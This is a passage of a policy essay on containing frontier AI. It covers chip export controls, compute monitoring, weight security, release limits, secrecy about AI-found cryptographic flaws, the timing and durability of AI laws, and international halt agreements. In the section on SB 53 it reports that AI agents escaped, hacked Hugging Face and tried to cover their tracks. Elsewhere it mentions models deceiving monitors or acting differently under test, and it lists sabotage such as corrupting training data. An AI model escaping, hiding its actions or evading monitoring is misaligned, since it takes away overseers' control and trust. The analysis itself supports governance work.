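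Supporters reply that Chinese chipmakers are short of machines, not customers or money, because the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's, and Huawei planned to release a chip close to the H200 only at the end of 2027, more than three years after Nvidia began shipping the H200. Estimates of Huawei's total output for 2026 average about 390,000 H200-equivalents. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, more orders from companies such as Alibaba would not increase its output.

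This reply is strong for the next few years but weaker after that, because guaranteed customers give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own machines. The equipment controls also have a large gap. ASML can still sell China some of its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are older than its extreme ultraviolet machines but can make fairly advanced chips. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban these exports, by the end of 2026.

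American policy has not consistently followed either side of this argument. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and it allowed them again that summer. The January 2026 rule then permitted sales of up to about 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's expected output. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so sales on that scale would send China more computing power than the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Every reversal also shows Chinese buyers that the supply could stop again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the controls robustly, and considers a middle path more likely. A middle path may combine the drawbacks of both, since China would get many of the chips and keep its reason to replace them.

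### Using chips to watch developers

Export controls decide which countries get chips. Governments could also use chips to see or limit what developers do with them, including at home. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to do this, though they do not all favour each one:

- Cloud companies and developers could report very large training runs.
- An international registry could record who owns each AI chip.
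- Manufacturers could limit how many chips can be linked together at high speed, so that nobody could secretly combine thousands of them to train one model.
- A large training run could require digital approval from several parties before it starts.

A registry would have helped the senators, who could not find out how many chips Megaspeed had received or where they were. But it would have to do more than record sales, because owners can move chips afterwards. One proposal is to check a chip's location by having a trusted computer in Singapore send it a coded message and time the reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because even light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. If a smuggler disconnected the chip, the missing reply would alert inspectors.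 The check does not work on many chips already sold, because they lack the necessary security features.

Any limit based on compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run just under a fixed limit can achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. A government can keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to monitor more and more universities and ordinary companies. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, but accept that this misses small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous.

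### Protecting the weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can still monitor its model and switch it off. In the United States this is now mostly the company's own responsibility. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the government formally removed that control in November 2026. (A thief would not have applied for a licence anyway.)

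Ordinary good security is enough to stop an amateur hacker from stealing model weights, but a determined state is much harder to stop because it can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else has discovered. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company at that level would keep a few copies of the weights on an isolated network and encrypt them even while the chips use them. It would also vet its staff thoroughly and inspect its hardware. RAND's researchers thought that no company could reach this level yet and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

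One of the more promising defences against the theft of model weights relies on the large size of the file. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes only hours over a fast connection, but a company can physically limit how much data leaves the building. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 140 days to take even the compressed 1.4-terabyte version. The same daily limit would allow about 2.5 billion tokens of text, which is plenty for researchers testing an unreleased model. A popular chatbot produces far more, so the defence is weakest for the models with the most users.

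Strict security also slows a company down. Engineers who work with the weights every day would have to do so in special rooms, with a second person approving each step, while competitors carried on as before. This is a good reason for a law that applies to every frontier developer.

Even perfect security for model weights would not stop another company from training an equally good model, because the ideas are partly public and employees change jobs. If a rival is four months behind, stealing the weights would save it four months, so security can delay it by no more than that. Security matters much more against a small state or a criminal group, which may be years behind. There is little evidence about actual delays, because a victim may not notice a theft and a successful thief has no reason to announce it.

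### Limiting releases

Developers can also restrict who uses a model, or withhold it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In August two graduate students released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because of the students' release, OpenAI's caution had kept a full version from the public for only about six months. Repeating such work has become easier as training gets cheaper.

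Selective access works only if the developer keeps control of the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Anthropic kept control of the weights in April 2026, when it limited a model that could find long-hidden software flaws to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Open-weight models trail by about half a year in cybersecurity, so an arrangement like this gives defenders about that long, during which the selected organisations are safer than everyone else.

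A government could go further and forbid companies to publish the weights of dangerous models. Companies in its own country would have to comply, but the strongest open-weight models come from China. An American ban would stop Amazon from releasing the next Ergo but would not affect Moonshot unless China agreed to similar limits. It would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute calls the risk that people will misuse open models' growing hacking abilities "persistent and irreversible".

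If a developer releases the weights, the safeguards have to be inside the model. Training it to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because users can fine-tune the refusals away, and many such altered models are available online. A more durable method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. Their models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, and their other abilities did not suffer. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

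Moonshot applied the method to hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal took away 9.5 points of Kimi's 57.5-point improvement, about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 96% of the time with the filtered model and 99% with the unfiltered one. Filtering probably worked less well here than in biology because hacking depends so much on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with a collection of hacking texts could also train the downloaded model further and perhaps recover some of the lost ability.

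Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up performance it could have advertised. Its result also shows that partial containment can make a new model less dangerous than it would have been but still much more dangerous than the previous one. A measure that removes a sixth of each new model's gain only slightly slows the growth of the danger.

### Keeping discoveries secret

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to contain research findings rather than a whole model. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake will not fix them. Users have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and which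 the companies say is unaffected.

The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks of this kind. The statement describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The official warnings on 2 December were harder to interpret. Three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). None of them named an affected algorithm.

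This secret is easier to protect than chips or weights because very few people have to keep it, and they have strong reasons to do so. The main danger is that somebody else will find the same weaknesses. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, made this point that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and an adversary would keep looking after the defenders stopped.

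The case itself supports her, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. The history of cryptography does too. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out what is now called RSA encryption in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret, but three academics in America reinvented it in 1977. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept quiet about it at the request of the National Security Agency. Outsiders rediscovered it only in the late 1980s. One secret lasted four years and the other well over ten, but the people looking for them did not have AI. Even without details, the announcement also helps rivals, who learn from it that there is something to find and that the newer methods are not the place to look.

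Goldwasser's argument is stronger against a pause in research than against secrecy about the results. If others will eventually find the weaknesses, defenders need to find them first and have time to replace the affected systems before attackers learn how to break them. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will probably take longer, especially those with old equipment that is hard to update. In 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, was still planning to allow some of the older methods until 2035. But secrecy cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, because changing the encryption now does not protect existing copies.

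## Whether governments can regulate AI in time

The US government restricted chip sales to China using export powers it already had, but rules about how companies train, test and release AI models mostly need new laws. Sceptics of control doubt these laws for three reasons. Lawmakers may act too early or too late. They may know too little to choose the right rule. Even if they choose the right one, a veto, a lobbying campaign or the next president may block or undo it.

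### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described the timing problem in 1980, and lawyers still call it the Collingridge dilemma. Chesterman (2023) explains that a government could control a new technology early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

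Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. New versions arrive quickly, their workings are opaque, one system can spread across many industries, and a failure in one place can set off others. Because the systems are opaque, it takes longer for anyone to know enough to act. Rapid development also shortens the period when acting is still easy, which for an open-weight model ends on the day of release.

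Legislatures usually take longer to pass a law than open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier. By Epoch AI's averages, open-weight models trail by only three or four months, so a legislature that starts drafting when a dangerous capability first appears will usually finish after anyone can download it. California passed its main AI safety law, SB 53, quickly, but the bill still took from January to September 2025 to go from introduction to signature, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union took much longer over its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models during negotiations.

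Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* cites China as an example of a rule going out of date almost immediately. In November 2022, China issued provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images and voices, and ChatGPT appeared within days. But China issued new rules for generative AI the following July, which suggests that a government can fix an outdated rule in about eight months, though one that has to persuade opposition parties may take longer.

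Waiting has drawbacks too. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which favours rules that gather information early. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law on similar grounds. It calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53 as a way to make companies produce the evidence that later laws will need.

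This works for dangers that give some warning, as AI hacking has, but it helps much less if the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe.

### What regulators don't know

According to The Regulatory Review, officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the pressure vessels, which could explode. AI regulators could also focus on the wrong risks. Kolt (2024) calls rare and very harmful events that look obvious only in hindsight "algorithmic black swans", and argues that they are hard to foresee because progress in AI is hard to foresee.

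Developers are often surprised by their own models, but they know more about them than officials do. They see a model months before the public does, they have the records of failed tests, and they can pay staff far more than governments can. People who understand the subject also move into both government and AI companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives AI incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

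Intelligence agencies know things about hacking and weapons that no AI developer does, and the US federal government has started to use that knowledge. Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026 and reproduced by AGORA, directs agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

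Most other rules apply to models based on their training compute. This is useful because a company can calculate the figure before it starts training, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. But the figure doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is.

California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and a new capability first takes 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold. The compute needed will fall below the threshold after ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is about 2.1 years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. This lower threshold doubles the time but also covers many more models.

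A threshold in dollars fails sooner than one in compute, because chips also get cheaper. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year (g = 3) and hardware prices fall 1.4-fold, the cost of that capability falls 4.2-fold a year. The cost of training a model that takes $1 billion today would then fall below $100 million in about 1.6 years. A pure compute threshold, meanwhile, covers more companies as chips get cheaper. After five years, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost about $19 million, and a law meant for the largest companies would start to cover fairly ordinary ones.

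California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to both kinds of threshold when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which again sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a mistaken threshold does less damage in a law that mostly requires paperwork, and SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year. However, the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass.

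SB 53 also applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a start-up that had raised billions from investors and hadn't sold anything yet. Such a company would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition of a frontier model counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model. A developer could therefore apparently distil a strong model and stay under the limit.

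A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating large developers as whole businesses instead of regulating individual models, much as governments supervise banks and insurers, whose risky products also change fast. Supervisors could then follow a company's work as it changed, without having to guess which technical threshold will matter in 2028. This seems better than a compute threshold for the few companies at the frontier, but it doesn't address the small, dangerous models that Newsom warned about.

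### What has happened to the rules so far

The record since 2023 gives the third doubt, about whether rules last, a fair amount of support.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
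| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plans, a means of shutting models down, and liability for harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, and makers and users of high-risk systems | Documentation and risk management, with some uses banned | Partly in force, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
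| US executive order, December 2025 | Federal agencies, acting against states | Lawsuits over state AI laws and limits on some funding | In force, but unable to cancel a state law |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, and developers who volunteer | Up to 30 days' early access for the government | In force and voluntary |

President Joe Biden based the reporting duties in his 2023 executive order on AI on a 1950 defence production law. The Commerce Department was still working on the detailed rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Executive orders are quick to make and quick to undo because each step needs only the president's signature.

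Statutes are more durable, but the stronger ones have had trouble passing. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to California's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds that the rules would have applied to anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying a model covered by the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

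Wiener's next attempt was SB 53. It drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that set out principles without backing any bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that legislators traded away its liability provisions. The law still requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that group. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

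California's first AI safety law did badly in its first real test, when OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the state said the incident fell below the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the reportable categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody was physically harmed. One category covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, and the incident arguably came close to qualifying because the agents had at times tried to cover their tracks. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, and he has a good case here, because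 it would have required reports of incidents that raised the risk of disaster, including a model acting without a user's request, whether or not they hurt anyone.

The EU has a broader law but has delayed its rules for high-risk systems. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* describes the AI Act as mainly sorting uses of AI by risk and banning a few. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These requirements were to take effect in August 2026 for most systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards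 had not finished them.

This delay matters less for containment than it might seem. The postponed duties mostly cover everyday decisions on jobs, credit and schooling. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, including testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, have applied since August 2025.

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 tried to remove state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the order's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. But a president cannot repeal a state's law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New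 AI Litigation Task Force* points out that Congress set the earlier federal limits on state rules for airlines and car emissions, while this task force has to win in court.

The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline and still had not published the list when the Justice Department joined its first case that spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The Justice Department argued that requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or the sexes was unconstitutional. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a new federal proposal still singled it out. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado had already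 delayed the law before Trump signed the order.

Elsewhere the order seems to have had little effect. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after it was issued. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI (California, New York and Illinois). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around published frameworks despite federal opposition.

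Congress could override the states, and both drafts in circulation would do so. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger Senate draft with a legal duty of care and a power to block releases. Neither draft had become law by early December, nor had the principles Amodei had published for a bill of his own.

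The rules that have lasted mostly require disclosure, while those with liability or an off switch have failed or been given up in negotiations. That could change, because California legislators introduced several much tougher bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that one of them, SB 27, could limit how much compute companies use for AI research and how fast capabilities advance, and that it would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the House draft could conflict with some of the new proposals if Congress passed it as written.

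### Rules that can adapt

Supporters of regulation answer that governments have regulated poorly understood technologies before. Representative Ted Lieu compares AI with medicines in The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?*. Regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands, because a trial can show whether a drug helps or harms without showing why. American officials began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926, when flying was still dangerous and poorly understood.

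Drug and aviation regulation are fair comparisons for AI, but their history is less comforting than it sounds. American drug companies did not have to show that a medicine was safe before selling it until 1938, after a liquid antibiotic had killed about 100 people. Congress created the modern aviation regulator in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128. In both industries, strong rules followed disasters that society could survive. AI is also harder to test. Unlike a pill, a model may respond differently because it is being tested, and developers keep changing it after release by updating it and connecting it to new tools.

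Aviation offers a direct fix for the reporting rule in California's SB 53. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, so investigators can learn from them. California's rule mostly covers the equivalent of crashes. Lowering its threshold to include any unauthorised break-in by a model, or any theft of model weights, would take only a few lines of new text.

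Liability deals with the knowledge problem by having courts judge afterwards whether a company took reasonable care, so they don't need to know the right safety measure in advance. The prospect of paying damages gives the company, which knows the most, a reason to find that measure itself. Courts can also tighten the standard as good practice improves, without a new law.

Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the expected payment is at most $100 million, so the company bears at most 1% of the risk it creates. Liability is well suited to cases such as hacked customers, but much too weak for the catastrophes that worry Suleyman. Courts would also struggle to trace harm to the maker of an open-weight model that strangers had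 altered. The White House also opposes much of this liability. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a proposal to Congress from March, says states should not penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully.

The third way to keep a law current is to delegate the standards. The legislature sets a goal and leaves the details to an agency, a standards body or the companies themselves, who can revise them faster. SB 53 does this with its frameworks, and the EU with its technical standards. The European delay shows one weakness of this approach, which is that a law that depends on standards can't properly take effect until they are written. California avoided that by letting each company write its own framework, but a company under pressure from rivals can weaken its framework as easily as strengthen it.

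Regulating AI in time is more manageable because so few companies train frontier models. An agency with a few dozen good engineers could know each company well, as a bank supervisor knows the largest banks, and might spot a dangerous capability before release. But capabilities soon spread to companies and individuals whom nobody is watching, so the early warning is useful mainly if someone acts on it before then.

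### The case against licensing

Licensing would give an agency the most power to act. Before training or releasing a model above a set threshold, a company would submit its test results and security plans and wait for approval. The agency could refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence later. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for such an agency in May 2023, and Suleyman has also called for licensing. The burden of proof would fall on the company, which knows the most about its model, and officials could change the conditions without new legislation.

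Free-market critics object to requiring permission for new technology. Adam Thierer argues in his book *Permissionless Innovation* that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default" unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) argued that viruses and atomic bombs are real dangers but "many AI risks are still vague". Trump's June 2026 order states that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

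Critics who support open-source AI worry more about who would hold the licences. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in a 2023 essay that strict licensing and surveillance would "likely be ineffective or counterproductive, concentrating power in unsustainable ways". He argued that whoever has a full model has far more power than people who can only use products built on it, so licensing would protect those with the most power. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, wrote the same year, "There should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever."

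ITIF's complaint now holds up poorly for hacking, where harm has been documented, and better for extinction. Thierer's rule suits harms that people can repair afterwards, as they can with most new products. It suits open-weight models worst, because his remedy is to deal with problems later and a release can't be reversed.

Howard's objection is harder to answer because any licence that required a developer to be able to switch its model off would amount to a ban on open weights. SB 1047 avoided this by applying its shutdown duty only to models that a developer directly controlled, but it therefore did not cover downloaded copies, which are the ones that spread. A licensing agency has to choose between forbidding powerful open models, risking the concentration of power that Howard fears, and accepting that it has no authority over them after release.

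The Senate draft may offer a compromise by letting officials block unsafe models without requiring companies to apply before every release. Its effect would depend largely on who has the burden of proof. Under a licence, a company has to show that its model is safe enough. If officials had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, they would need to learn more than the developer was willing to tell them, and do so before the release date.

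## Whether rival states can hold back together

A national law slows only the companies it applies to. If American developers had to wait for a safety review while Chinese developers carried on, China would gain the time America lost, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about America. According to this race objection, neither country will slow down, even if both would be safer if they did. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that each government also sees the other as the problem.

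### The race as a game

We can make the objection precise with a simple game in which two countries each choose to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The scores are invented, and a higher score is better for the country that receives it.

| Choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing scores higher either way, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

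Suppose that racing is dangerous even for the winner, because a country in a hurry may lose control of what it builds. If this lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, each country does best by making the same choice as the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 3p on average, and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back therefore scores higher if a country is more than 50% confident that its rival will do the same.

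Much of the political disagreement is about whether the lone racer's score should be 4 or 2. People who expect the winner to control superintelligence will choose 4, and those who expect it to lose control will choose 2 or less. Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control could therefore make cooperation easier even before anyone signs a treaty, if both governments believe it.

Verification changes both versions. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a secret racer early enough for the other country to start racing too, in which case both end up with 1. In the stag hunt, the confidence a country needs in its rival falls from 50% to (1 − q)/2, or 25% if inspectors catch half of all cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that is sure of its rival can expect 4(1 − q) + q from cheating, which is less than the 3 it gets from holding back once q is more than a third. If it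 is only 50% confident in its rival, q has to reach 50%. Inspections can therefore work without being perfect, but they have to be early, because catching a cheat who has already built superintelligence is of little use.

The model assumes that the two countries are equally strong. A country that expects to win might score a race between the two at more than 3. It would then prefer the race to the agreement, and inspections would not persuade it to stop. The model also treats each country as one player, though companies and armies may want different things, and leaves out everyone else. It has only two speeds and one round, whereas real governments can slow down in small steps and respond to each other over years. Those options make cooperation easier, unless a single round could decide everything.

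If one state loses control of a superintelligence, the state that held back may suffer too. Joining the race might still be worse than staying out, because two reckless projects could be much more dangerous than one.

### An agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan for holding back together comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. Its main rules are:

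- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)
- Research that would advance frontier AI, or make the agreement harder to verify, is illegal.

These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and California's law applies only from 10²⁶. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about five years to reach the forbidden level, but only 18 days to reach the level that needs approval. The rule on chips would therefore make a forbidden run extremely slow but would not prevent smaller secret ones.

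Governments would look for the chips by combining sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower tips. Inspectors would have constant physical access at first, and tamper-resistant features on the chips might later replace some inspections. The United States and China would also check on each other independently. Other countries would get access to AI infrastructure for joining and could face sanctions for refusing.

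The agreement has to be global because a partial one would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may already be too long, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind in December 2026.

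In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they expect a halt to AI development to fail. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief.) Most proposals would stop development when a model shows a dangerous ability such as hacking, but armies want those abilities. Without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret, so both would carry on and the treaty would be "toothless". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think countries will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it.

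The proposed agreement deals well with the point about secrecy, because it relies on verification throughout and because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from very few makers. It deals less well with the point about what armies want, since a government that wants these abilities badly enough won't sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and that the agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology, risk exposing secrets and open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think racing is worse. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 10% they use as an example, it is hard to disagree, but a president who puts it near zero would see only the drawbacks.

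Inspectors would also start with a poor idea of how many chips there were to inspect. Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips smugglers had brought to China by the end of 2025 differ by more than a million, while the agreement would require governments to account for groups as small as 17 chips.

### Checking research as well as chips

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training, so the agreement also bans some research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

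*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, some of them not yet ready to use. Several have precedents. The American securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and an AI treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Full-time auditors could work inside AI companies, as resident inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it broke the rules. Inspectors could demand to visit any site at short notice. Countries can already request such inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, but none ever has.

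Many important experiments are too small for inspectors to find. A study of the ideas behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that researchers had developed about half of those ideas with fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable, and the agreement would allow people to own 16 H100s.

A partial reply is that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Researchers have to run bigger tests to find out which ideas will improve a frontier model, and those tests are easier to spot. Also, perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do this work, and most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, algorithmic improvements that now take a year would take 10 to 100 years. Progress would probably slow by less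 than that, because the researchers who carried on could start with the most promising ideas.

The guess also assumes that people do the research. Prison deters people, but AI systems already do a growing share of this work, and anyone with the weights can copy them. Copies are harder to find than scientists, although inspectors could monitor an AI system far more closely than they could decently monitor a person. Criminal law also would not stop a secret government project, because no government would prosecute scientists for following its orders. The main tools against such a project are spies and defectors, which took more than a decade to expose the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Verifying research therefore looks more promising for companies and universities than for the rival governments that the race objection is about.

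### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can restrain each other without trust. A country has reason to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. A threatened country will therefore try to stop the project, and a rival that expects this has less reason to begin. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

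They describe a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how the project is going.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
3. The attacker openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or their power stations.
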